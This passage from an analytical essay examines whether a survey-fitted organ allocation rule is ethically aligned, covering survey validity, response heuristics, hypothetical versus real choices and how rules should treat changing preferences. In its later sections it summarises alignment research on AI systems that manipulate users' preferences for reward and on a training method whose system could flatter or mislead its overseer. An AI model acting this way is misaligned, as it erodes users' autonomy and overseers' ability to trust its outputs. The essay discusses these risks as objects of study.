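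Researchers therefore test validity in other ways, which *Saying yes, doing no?* (Huls, 2022) sorts into three types. Content validity means that respondents understand the questions and the survey includes everything relevant. Construct validity means that the results fit the theory, agree with other methods and differ between groups as expected. Criterion validity means that survey choices predict real ones. All three concern how well a survey captures what people prefer, so a survey could meet all of them and still record a preference that nobody should act on.

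### Prejudice can be perfectly consistent

A respondent who always gives the organ to the patient born in the country would have a response stability of 100%, and a model with a single weight would predict every answer. More generally, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that the standard theory of rational choice explains how to satisfy preferences but doesn't say which preferences are acceptable.

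Designers can reply that they would never include such an attribute, and most of the public would probably support them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Almost all said, without prompting, that characteristics such as race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count.

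Leaving an attribute out doesn't remove its influence if other attributes are linked to it. Some interviewees wanted to lower a patient's priority for serious crimes, while three objected to such social criteria because they could make existing biases worse. Suppose the donor-organ rule took off 0.5 points for a criminal record, and 30% of patients in one ethnic group had a record compared with 10% in another, partly because the police stop people in the first group more often. The first group's average score would fall by 0.15 points and the second group's by 0.05. The difference of 0.10 points is worth a year of life, even if none of the respondents was prejudiced against either group. An auditor can calculate this difference from past cases but wouldn't find it by retesting the respondents.

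### Shortcuts and principles

People who look at one attribute and ignore the rest also answer consistently. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, the participants with steadier answers relied on fewer attributes. Some of them may have held a simple principle, while others may just have wanted to finish the survey.

*Exploring heuristics and assessing their impact in discrete choice experiments* (2026) reanalyses three health surveys and estimates that up to 22% of respondents probably used a particular shortcut. In one analysis, allowing for a group who considered only the risk of side effects raised the estimated average willingness to pay for antibiotics that contribute little to antibiotic resistance by €15.63 per treatment. The shortcut had distorted a rate of substitution, and a decision rule fitted to a survey is based on such rates.

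An auditor can't assume that everyone who refuses to trade one attribute for another is taking a shortcut. For *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025) added two test questions to a survey of 201 people and asked those who failed to explain their choices. Of the 34 who failed, about 40% gave reasons other than ignoring attributes or simplifying the task. The researchers recommend treating a failed test as an unexpected answer to investigate further.

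Cairns, van der Pol and Lloyd point out in *Decision making heuristics and the elicitation of preferences* that a survey may also offer too narrow a range of trade-offs. Suppose someone thinks one child should count as much as 30 years of life, but the patients in the survey never differ by more than 20 years. This person will always choose the patient with more children, and so will someone who never reads the number of years. A question with one child on one side and 40 years on the other would distinguish them.

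An auditor could also repeat some questions in an easier form, in which only two attributes differ. A respondent who makes trade-offs only in the easier questions was probably using a shortcut in the harder ones. One who still refuses to make trade-offs, and can explain why, may hold a principle that the rule ought to respect.

### Reasons the formula has no place for

The kidney interviews also show how a rule can predict people's answers without matching their reasoning. Keswani and colleagues asked participants to imagine serving as community members on a hospital committee designing kidney allocation rules. Participants discussed which attributes should matter, then chose one patient from each of three pairs, explaining their choices as they went.

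Half of the 20 participants used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. Three considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One of them explained that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there is one child or two. Four counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average. Two said that dependent children matter only when they are young, or when the patient is young enough to suggest that the children are too.

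An additive formula can't represent this reasoning. Suppose a respondent gives a patient 0.6 points for having any children, while the donor-organ rule gives 0.3 points per child. They agree about patients with two children or none. But suppose one patient has four children, and the other has one child and would gain eight more years. The rule gives the first patient 0.9 extra points for children and the second 0.8 for years, so it chooses the first. The respondent gives both patients the same points for children and would choose the second. If the survey contained few pairs like this one, the rule could predict almost all of the respondent's answers and still be wrong about patients with large families.

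People can also agree on a patient for different reasons. The interviews included the pair that had split Boerstler and colleagues' participants almost evenly. For that pair, one interviewee chose patient A because A had a dependent, and another because A had waited longer. Their choices would match in any retest of the pair, but they would disagree about a patient who had a dependent and had just joined the list.

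Better models could solve part of the problem. Analysts can add thresholds and interactions to a logit model, and Keswani and colleagues suggest combining points with if-then rules. The additive formula also has something in common with how people think. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, most participants gave the highest ratings to if-then rules and to weighing the attributes, and many chose weighing as the best match, though none could give precise weights. The interviews are limited evidence, since each person judged only three pairs and people's explanations may not describe how they really decide.

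Missing information is harder to correct for. Four interviewees said they needed to know more about the patients, and that knowing more might change their decision. A respondent who fills the gap with the same assumption every time will look consistent. For example, someone may always picture "two dependents" as small children, and the rule will then apply the weight they gave those children to a patient who supports two adult brothers.

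### Whose answers count

A rule can match the wrong people's preferences. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which ethicists, health professionals and the public preferred significantly different organ allocation policies. Other studies they cite found that kidney specialists tend to put patients' health first and would leave social questions to policymakers, while patients consider both medical and personal characteristics relevant. The groups in the US lung survey disagreed too. If each group repeated its answers in a retest, the hospital would have several reliable sets of weights and still have to choose between them.

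Averaging the weights doesn't avoid choosing between respondents who disagree. Suppose half of them think a child should count as much as five years of life and the other half think one year. The average is three years, as in the donor-organ rule, though nobody holds that view. When one patient has an extra child and the other would gain two more years, the rule prioritizes the patient with the extra child, as the first half would. If the other patient would gain four more years, the rule prioritizes that patient, as the second half would.

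One could defend the average as a fair compromise, since each half wins some of the disputed cases. That is a moral argument about how to treat people who disagree, and it doesn't follow from the survey answers. Surveying the general public instead of patients, or counting patients' answers twice, also requires a moral argument from outside the survey. The flip rate between two groups' weights shows how many decisions depend on the choice between them.

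### Hypothetical patients and real ones

Survey respondents don't have to live with their choices. Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, pooled six studies that compared predictions from choice experiments with what people did, such as whether they got vaccinated. The predictions were right for 88% of the people who took up what was on offer (sensitivity), but for only 34% of those who didn't (specificity).

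Suppose 60 out of 100 people get a vaccine. At these rates, the model would correctly predict 53 of them but would also wrongly predict that 26 of the other 40 would get it, for a total of 79. Quaife and colleagues warn that the true accuracy could be lower. Most of the studies lacked data on the real behaviour of some respondents, and if people who took up the offer were easier to follow up, the results would overstate the method's accuracy.

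Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025) pooled ten studies in their update, *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, and found a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 52%. A summary measure of accuracy (0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.60 to 0.81. But the studies differed so much that these averages are a poor guide to how well any particular survey will predict.

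Higher accuracy figures can come from easier tests. *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* (de Bekker-Grob, Swait and colleagues, 2019) correctly predicted more than 93% of people's choices about flu vaccination and bowel cancer screening with its most promising design and model. These choices were answers to another question in the same survey, and that question included the information people would receive with a real invitation. The researchers call this test a minimum requirement, because a model that failed it would also fail to predict real choices.

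None of these studies directly tests an organ allocation rule. Most are about whether people accept something for themselves, while an allocation rule depends on rates of substitution between other people's claims. Zhang and colleagues report that none of the studies they reviewed checked rates of substitution against real behaviour. Such a check is rarely possible for life-or-death allocation. The 40 newborn cases from Groningen are an exception, and in those the parents' wishes seemed to count for more than they did in the survey.

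Experiments show that the moral choices people say they would make can differ widely from the ones people actually make. In a 2018 experiment, people could let five mice receive an electric shock or press a button to divert it to a single mouse. People who only imagined the situation were twice as likely to do nothing as people who faced the cages, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*. Participants' preference for judging by outcomes was associated with what they said they would do, but not with what people did in the laboratory.

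Psyche's *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* describes a later experiment that used human volunteers. Participants answered hypothetical dilemmas. Two weeks later, they could let two volunteers receive a painful but safe shock, or walk up to a third, look them in the eyes and choose them instead. This time, the hypothetical answers partly predicted what people did.

More detailed scenarios may narrow the gap between hypothetical and real moral choices. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) found that the two could contradict each other dramatically, but that the gap shrank as the researchers added information about the situation. Personal gain was one factor in people's decisions. Respondents who allocate a kidney between two strangers have nothing to gain, so the gap may be smaller for them.

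Researchers can also ask people to take the questions more seriously. In *Do we say what we do?*, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 651 people about organ transplant policies that differed in their cost, the lives they would save and the quality of life they would bring. Before answering, some respondents read a warning that people often answer hypothetical questions unrealistically and a plea to choose as if the situation were real. They were willing to pay less than the other respondents to save lives, but no less to improve quality of life. Two hospitals could therefore use the same questions with different introductions and get different weights, even if every respondent answered consistently.

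We can't tell from the script which answers to use, because it may have made people more realistic or suggested that they should care more about money. Real behaviour isn't always the better moral guide. A doctor might say that a patient's income should never matter but give richer patients more time. The doctor's survey answer would fail to predict behaviour, but a hospital would do better to build that answer into its rule. Predicting behaviour is the right test for a forecast of vaccine uptake, but an allocation rule is supposed to do what people think *should* happen. For that reason, Boerstler and colleagues asked participants who should get the kidney, not whom they would give it to.

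### Predicting people's choices without their agreement

Even when people are asked what should happen, they can give answers they wouldn't want a rule to copy. In the kidney interviews, some participants worried that they were biased, for example that being parents led them to favour patients with dependents. They hoped an AI system would be more objective. A model fitted to their choices would reproduce the preference they distrusted, and a more accurate model would reproduce it more closely.

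Keswani and colleagues report that participants also tended to confuse how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. The two can differ for good reasons. Someone might use the number of dependents to settle one hard case but object to a public rule that takes points away from everyone without children.

People may also object to leaving the decision to a rule. Thirteen of the 20 interviewees thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and under substantial human oversight. Even if a model predicted all 20 people's answers perfectly, most of them would still object to it making the final decision alone.

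An auditor can find out more by showing people the finished rule, some of the decisions it would make and who would lose from it, and asking whether they would accept it. But people may approve of a principle such as "help those who benefit most" until they see that it sends most organs to younger patients, and they may approve of a rule simply because a hospital already uses it. Their choices between specific patients can show that they don't really accept a principle they approved, so the auditor needs both kinds of answer. If the two conflict, the auditor can point this out and let people revise either one.

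### What inconsistent answers show

The consistency of people's answers can't prove that a rule is aligned or misaligned. People with perfectly stable values will still reverse close choices. When a respondent thinks two patients have equally strong claims, neither decision goes against their values. They might object to a rule that always favours the same type of patient in such cases, and prefer a lottery.

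A person may prefer neither of two options, yet not see them as equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between risking poverty in a democratic country and living securely in a country without political freedom. Philosophers call the values in such a choice incommensurable, meaning that the person has no common scale for comparing them.

Small improvements to one option can distinguish a tie from indecision between incommensurable values. If two patients are tied under the donor-organ rule's weights, five more years of life for one of them raises that patient's predicted share of choices from 50% to 62%, and ten more years raises it to 73%. Someone with no common scale for the two patients' claims may remain undecided after either change. A tired respondent would also react weakly to the extra years, but would be erratic even when one patient is better in every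 way, a choice that someone facing incommensurable values would make without trouble. The logit model can't represent this kind of indecision because it gives every pair of patients a definite difference in value and treats reversed answers as noise.

People also reverse their answers because they have learned something. Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds about whether an attribute mattered while explaining their answers. One had said that working hours shouldn't count, then started using them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Keswani and colleagues interpret such changes as people working out what they think. The revised answer may reflect the person's values better than the first, although a retest would count the change as an inconsistency.

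Some reversals are a reason for concern, such as when a respondent favours whichever patient appears on the left of the screen. The auditor can distinguish these from reversals caused by close cases or by learning. If the screen layout is the cause, the respondent's choice changes when the patients swap sides. Reversals in close cases become less common as the gap between the patients grows. People who have learned something can usually explain what changed their mind.

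The hospital can't say that its rule gives "the public's answer" about two patients if most people would change their answer next week. It needs some other justification for those cases, such as a fair procedure for breaking ties.

### Preferences or reasons as the target

Whether any survey could establish ethical alignment depends on what a rule should be aligned with. One view is that people's preferences are the best target available. Experts disagree about ethics, and designers who ignore the public will put their own values into the rule, perhaps without noticing. Preferences can at least be collected openly, in surveys that other researchers can repeat. There is also a moral argument that people should have a say in decisions that affect them.

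Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the basic target of alignment. A preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the person's reasons, so it gives little guidance about new kinds of cases, where people with the same preferences may disagree. A preference may also be morally unacceptable. They argue that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on. Such standards might require an organ allocation system to give priority to the most urgent cases and never to disadvantage anyone for a disability.

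They also propose a different model of how people decide. A person first evaluates the options separately on each value, such as need, benefit and fairness. The person then tries to weigh these evaluations against each other, which may not be possible for every pair, and finally decides. The donor-organ rule always produces a score, but a decision tool that worked this way could report that need favours one patient and benefit the other, and pass the case to a committee when there is no accepted way to weigh them.

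Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' criticism doesn't apply equally to every rule fitted to preferences. They accept the approach for narrow tasks without sharp moral dilemmas, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. An organ allocation rule is narrow, because it does one job and can't pursue goals of its own, but it doesn't meet their conditions because its decisions are sharp moral dilemmas.

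A defender of preferences can answer that the alternative also depends on surveys, because someone has to find out whether the stakeholders agree on a standard. Their answers may be as unstable, hypothetical and prejudiced as choices between patients. The main difference is that people in a negotiation have to give reasons that others might accept. This makes it harder to defend a prejudice, though a confident majority may still get its way.

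*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds an objection that better surveys wouldn't remove. People form their preferences partly by dealing with a system, so a system can satisfy them either by respecting what they want or by shaping it. If doctors have adopted the donor-organ rule's priorities by working with it, their agreement with it is weak evidence of alignment.

The best-known case of this dispute is the Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. It asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and other researchers used the answers to train models that make such choices. Respondents strongly favoured saving younger people over older ones. A German government commission had decided in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age.

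Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected in 2020 that the survey had forced people to choose between types of victim. When they added the option of treating everyone the same, most people chose it. Respondents could therefore give consistent answers about whether to save the young or the old while believing that a car should ignore age. Michael Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton instead examined how the answers are combined. They showed in 2023 that if designers average people's weights, a minority can win less than its proportional share of the disputed cases, even when everyone answers honestly.

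Awad and colleagues argued in their defence that policymakers need to know what people think, because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars that follow rules they find offensive. They had not argued that the public should have the final word. Informing policymakers is a more modest use of a survey than setting a rule's weights, and it withstands most of the objections.

Hospitals could also use both approaches for different parts of a rule. A citizens' assembly, in which a selected group of people discusses a question at length and tries to agree, could decide which attributes may count and which must not. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining assemblies with interviews like theirs. A choice experiment could then estimate the weights of the permitted attributes, and the assembly could examine the resulting decisions before the hospital uses the rule. A later retest could check the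 weights, but to check the exclusions, the hospital would need to ask whether people still accept the assembly's reasons for them.

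## If preferences have changed, should the rule follow them?

Suppose an audit of the donor-organ rule finds that a child now counts as much as six years of life instead of three, and the retest was large enough to rule out noise. Of two patients, one has one more child and the other would gain four more years of life. The patient with more years to gain scores higher under the old weights, by 0.40 points to 0.30, but the patient with the extra child scores higher under the new ones, by 0.60 to 0.40. The hospital could adopt the new weights, keep the old ones, average the two, or adopt only the changes people endorse on reflection.

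Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem for a single person whose values change. The comparison with a public rule is imperfect, because someone who changes their mind has to live with the result, while most survey respondents will never need an organ. But the hospital must also decide which preferences have authority.

### The latest preferences

The simplest argument for following the latest preferences is that nobody holds the old ones any more. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who as a young man wanted above all to be a poet, later lost the desire, and asks whether it gives him any reason to write poems now. Richard Brandt, another philosopher, thought it would be strange to base any decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Newer preferences may also reflect what people have learned, as they probably did for the doctors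 who treated Covid-19 patients.

The hardest example for the view that only a person's latest preferences count is a deathbed change of mind. Bill has been an atheist all his life and has always valued facing death without religion. In his last hours he is terrified and wants a priest. On this view he should call one, which many people find hard to accept.

Pettigrew replies that Bill's values may not have changed, and that fear may be stopping him from acting on them. He compares Bill with Brenda, an atheist who converts after seeing Michelangelo's Pietà, while she still expects to live for many years. She is then fatally injured in a car accident and asks for a priest, and hardly anyone would object. Bill makes the same request, but the change behind it came about differently. A retest in the week after newspapers reported the death of a young mother on the waiting list might record something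 closer to Bill's fear than to Brenda's conversion.

Pettigrew also argues that past preferences sometimes deserve weight because of what people gave up for them. His example is Blandine, who spent years preparing for a career in music but has just lost interest in it and now wants to study physics. She could not have got her university place without that preparation, so Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give her former ambition some weight. Past living donors have a similar claim on a transplant system, since they gave up an organ and other patients benefited. If a new survey showed that the public cared less about rewarding them, what the donors wanted would still deserve some weight under this argument.

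### The original preferences

People sometimes fix a decision in advance because they expect to change for the worse. In another of Parfit's examples, which Pettigrew retells, a young Russian socialist called Pyotr signs a document that will give his future estates to the peasants. Only his wife, Anna, can cancel it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Years later, having lost his ideals, he asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse. A hospital might likewise want weights that don't change whenever a case attracts publicity.

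But Pyotr asked Anna to bind him, and the survey respondents did not ask to be bound. They said who should get an organ without saying how long their answer should apply. The poet example is harder to reconcile with keeping the original preferences, because nobody would make Parfit write poems for the rest of his life to satisfy an ambition he no longer has.

Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, offers a distinction that helps here. Someone values an adventurous life when young and a quiet life when old, and gets both at the right time. These numbers show how much each self values each period:

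| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Young self | +10 | −5 |
| Old self | −3 | +7 |

The young self's −5 could mean "I would hate to live quietly now", which is not an objection to a quiet old age. In that case only the +10 and the +7 count, for a total of 17. Or the young self might object now to how the old self will live, and the old self might regret the adventures. Then all four numbers count, and the total is 9.

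A respondent's support for giving children priority could be a view about what the hospital should do now, or about what it should do even after the public has changed its mind. If it is only a view about the present, the hospital doesn't wrong the respondent by updating the weights. Researchers could ask respondents which they mean, but the usual survey question, a choice between two patients, doesn't distinguish the two views.

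### An average over time

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and argues that decisions should use a weighted average of how much these selves value each outcome. For the donor-organ rule, an equally weighted average would make a child count as 4.5 years. Averaging limits the damage if the latest survey recorded a passing mood. But if people changed their minds because they learned that the old weights were based on a mistake, the average keeps half of that mistake.

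Averaging also has trouble with choices that change the chooser's preferences. Aneri can become a conservation officer, a job that all her selves would value at 6. Or she can join the police, which her past and present selves value at 2. Police work tends to make people value conformity, so her future self would value it at 18. With equal weights, the police job scores (2 + 2 + 18) / 3, or about 7.3, and beats the conservation job. It does so whenever the future self gets more than a quarter of the weight.

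By the same reasoning, a person could do better by learning to like an oppressive society than by improving it. Pettigrew finds this intolerable and proposes giving less weight to selves whose values are further from the present self's. This weighting protects Aneri from being talked out of her values too easily. In a public rule, it would give the least weight to the largest changes in preferences, including those that people had good reasons to make.

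The theory also doesn't set exact weights. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew acknowledges that duties to past and future selves leave a lot of room for choice. So a hospital that averages still has to decide how much weight to give the old survey.

### Changes that people stand by

Bill and Brenda suggest that a rule should follow a change only if it came about in the right way. Keswani and colleagues call a change legitimate if, for example, people have adopted new values or developed their judgment through experience and reflection, and arbitrary if it comes from tiredness, wandering attention or a cognitive bias. They argue that AI systems should follow legitimate changes and ignore arbitrary ones.

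Their kidney survey shows how hard it is to tell whether earlier or later answers are the better guide to people's preferences. The participants with steadier answers relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They may have been saving effort, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide. Or they may have started with a complicated approach and gradually worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better.

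More choices of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish a change in preferences from inattention. Suppose one respondent gets tired and stops reading the line about children, while another decides after much thought that children shouldn't count. For both, the weight on a child falls from 0.30 to zero and the weight on a year stays at 0.10. The gap between patients A and B from the original example grows from 0.4 to 1.0, so the chance of choosing A rises from 60% to 73%. The two respondents' predicted choices also match for every other pair of patients. Response times don't distinguish them either, because people answer faster both when they skip information and when they apply a simple principle.

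An auditor could learn more by repeating the questions several months later, in a shorter session. Keswani and colleagues' sessions were up to three days apart, so ordinary tiredness may have worn off between them, but boredom with the survey might not have. If the weight on children recovers, tiredness or boredom probably caused the drop. If it stays at zero, the respondent may have a settled view or just a habit of skipping that line.

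The auditor could then ask for reasons. Keswani and colleagues asked participants to rank the attributes and describe their strategy only after they had finished all five sessions, so the descriptions can't show why anyone had changed. Asking soon after a reversed answer would be more informative. Others can examine a reason such as that young children lose more than older ones when a parent dies, but a participant who doesn't remember seeing the number of children has given them no reason to examine.

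Another method is to show people both of their answers, without saying which came first, and ask which they stand by. If their preferences and scale haven't changed, they should choose each answer about half the time. If most people choose the later answer, their preferences have probably changed, and if most choose the earlier one, they were probably careless in the later survey. With 100 reversals, each from a different person, a split more uneven than about 60 to 40 would be hard to attribute to chance. Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out inconsistencies to people, but they didn't test whether this separates legitimate changes from arbitrary ones.

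The wording of such questions needs care. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers reworded a question to bring people's choices closer to a chosen model of preference. For one of the models tested, the rewording improved what an AI system learned from the answers. An auditor who asks "Do you still think children should matter this much?" may produce some of the change the audit is meant to measure.

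Endorsement on reflection is hard to interpret when the rule itself may have led someone to sincerely endorse the new preference.

### When the rule changed the preferences

After years of seeing the same kinds of patient put first, staff may start to think of that order as normal. The software also draws their attention to the attributes it displays and away from those it leaves out. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* reviews research finding that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mainly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. Doctors who approve the rule's choice in close cases might change in the same way, although they are approving a choice the rule made first.

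Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* starts from an extreme example of a choice that changes preferences. If you marry, you will wish you were single, and if you stay single, you will wish you were married. Bykvist argues that your feelings about a life count only while you are leading it. For the donor-organ rule, this would mean judging each set of weights by the views of people who live under it.

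That test favours any rule that people get used to. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that a preference adapted to someone's circumstances can be bad for them from the standpoint of one time and unobjectionable from another, so one that looks worrying beforehand may not be bad for the person who ends up with it. Asking only people who have already adapted therefore leaves out the standpoint from which the adaptation looks worst.

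Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a mathematical form. A standard model of an AI system that acts in steps, the Markov decision process, gives each step a reward according to fixed preferences. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. When the system takes action a in situation s, the probability of the next situation s′ and the next state of mind θ′ is

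T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The action can therefore change the person as well as the world. A person in state of mind θ values the step at R_θ(s, a, s′), and someone in a different state of mind may value the same step differently.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. Bob now rates being shown them at −100, but as a believer he would rate it at +100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, three steps of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and every further step adds 100. The best policy by this measure is to convert him. The mathematics can't show whether Bob's current or later rating is right, and the same numbers could also describe an influence that most people would welcome.

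Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system:

| Objective | Preferences used to judge each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so rewards influence even more |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Can lock people in or make them miserable later |
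| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Can still reward influence, and gives up on improving people's natural development |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the system must leave their natural development unchanged | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Still rewards influence that pays off at once, and makes the system less capable |
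| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and satisfying it can still change people |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

A system that uses only a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to influence them. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of a poet. Their character, Derek, wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would rate every later step at −10.

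The myopic objective fails for a different reason. It counts only the next step, so a recommender system optimizing it will choose clickbait, which people click now even though they lose trust later. A longer horizon would count that lost trust, but it would also let the system gain reward from slower kinds of influence, like the conversion of Bob.

ParetoUD, short for "Pareto unambiguous desirability", accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could reach. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be made better by one set of preferences without becoming worse by another. For the two patients at the start of this section, moving the organ to the patient with the extra child is a gain of 0.20 points by the new preferences and a loss of 0.10 by the old ones. If "doing nothing" means keeping the old rule, ParetoUD would reject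 the change. Keeping the old rule isn't neutral, because one of the patients goes without an organ either way.

The examples are very simple, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer already knows how people's preferences will develop. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. The donor-organ rule also can't plan to influence anyone, because it is a fixed formula, but the hospital can. If managers are judged on how rarely staff disagree with the rule, they could meet the target by training staff to accept it.

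### Refitting to people the rule has influenced

Carroll and colleagues warn that regular retraining may not undo lock-in. Once Bob is a believer, he will tell the system to carry on. The donor-organ rule could have a milder version of this problem. Suppose staff who had never used the rule would say that a child counts as six years, but using it moves them 80% of the way to the rule's figure of three, so they answer 3.6. If the hospital refits the rule to that answer, staff will next say 4.08, and the rule will take five refits to reach about five years. If staff adopt the rule's figure completely, refitting will never change it.

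Comparing users with non-users, as suggested for the panel, would reveal the gap between 3.6 and 6 years. But it wouldn't show that the non-users were right, because staff who use the rule may have learned something from watching what happened to the patients it chose.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, gives criteria for a similar distinction. It counts a change as genuine moral learning if the person has reflected on the AI system's view and feels that the new position represents their own values. It counts a change as distortion only if the influence came from the AI system in that conversation, so regret with some other cause doesn't qualify. An auditor could adapt these criteria for interviews with staff. They would work best for people who have started to doubt a view they took from the rule, because a doctor who had completely absorbed the rule's priorities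 would probably describe those priorities as their own.

### Two later proposals

Kanwal and Tran reply to Carroll and colleagues. They consider ParetoUD so cautious that it would often recommend inaction in real situations, and they argue that influence on preferences is normal and unavoidable. They would let a system pursue a person's wellbeing within limits. One limit caps the conflict the system may cause between a person's short-term wants and deeper values. Another, reflective endorsement, sets a maximum for how dissatisfied the person may be when they look back on what happened.

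Kanwal and Tran measure this dissatisfaction by the person's final preferences. If that were the only test, converting Bob would pass, because the converted Bob is glad it happened. They also propose limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs, which could rule out the conversion. But their proposal is a sketch, and someone would still have to decide how much influence is too much.

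*MONA* (2025) describes a training method relevant to Carroll and colleagues' myopic objective. The system looks only one step ahead, but part of its reward is an overseer's approval of that step. The researchers prove that such a system has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the approval it is about to receive, so it could gain by flattering or misleading the overseer.

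The safest way to apply these ideas to an organ allocation rule is to shield the people who judge it from its influence as much as possible. If people who don't use the rule show the same change in preferences, and most of them stand by the change and can explain it, the hospital has a good reason to update the weights. If only the rule's users show the change, the hospital should find out what they have learned before it adopts their new preferences.

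### Who may decide

Somebody still has to decide how much an old promise to donors should count, because an audit can't determine that. *Dementia decision making and changing selves* compares a person's present self to the head of a university department. The job rotates, and whoever holds it may favour their own projects a little but owes consideration to the other members. Similarly, a hospital board can change the rule today, but it also acts for people who gave something up under the old rule and for patients who will join the list later.

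A body that patients can hold to account should decide whether the rule follows changed preferences. The auditor shouldn't decide, since the same person would then be measuring the change and judging whether it mattered. A company that sells the software has a commercial interest in the answer. Survey respondents can say what they prefer, but nobody chose them to represent the patients. The accountable body should publish its reasons and consult the people affected before it acts, not afterwards as OPTN did with the 2026 lung weights.

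### What frequent refitting costs

A hospital that refits its rule every year will change it even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose people value one extra child the same as three extra years of life, and each survey estimates this value with a standard error of half a year. A patient with one extra child should then lose to someone who would gain 3.4 more years, but would win in about one year in five, when the estimate happened to be above 3.4. Patients could fairly complain that the result depended on which survey was in force.

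Even when preferences have really changed, updating the rule disrupts people who rely on it. Patients use it to decide whether to move closer to a hospital, and doctors use it to tell families what chance they have. Drug companies plan trials years before NICE assesses the results. Each new set of weights also makes it harder to compare outcomes from one year to the next, and gives organised groups another chance to fill the survey with their supporters.

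Delaying an update also leads to decisions that current preferences would reverse. At the 1.5% flip rate from the earlier example, a hospital that makes 1,000 decisions a year will make about 30 such decisions during a two-year delay. Whether that is worse than an unexpected change to the rule depends on who loses and how certain the new weights are.

A hospital can reduce both problems by deciding in advance when it will review the rule and how large a change in preferences would justify an update. It can require the change to appear in two surveys some months apart, which would filter out most passing moods. It can also give patients notice before the new weights apply. It shouldn't wait for the review date to fix a plain mistake, such as a wrongly coded blood type.

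Protecting people who relied on the old rule is harder on a waiting list than in drug assessment. NICE could propose using its new value set only for new evaluations because it assesses each treatment separately. Two patients who need the same organ must be ranked together, so keeping one patient's old points can prevent the other from getting the organ. The hospital could instead phase in the new weights, counting a child as four years, then five, then six. During the phase-in, the rule would match neither the old preferences nor the new ones, but no single sudden change would determine a patient's place on the list.
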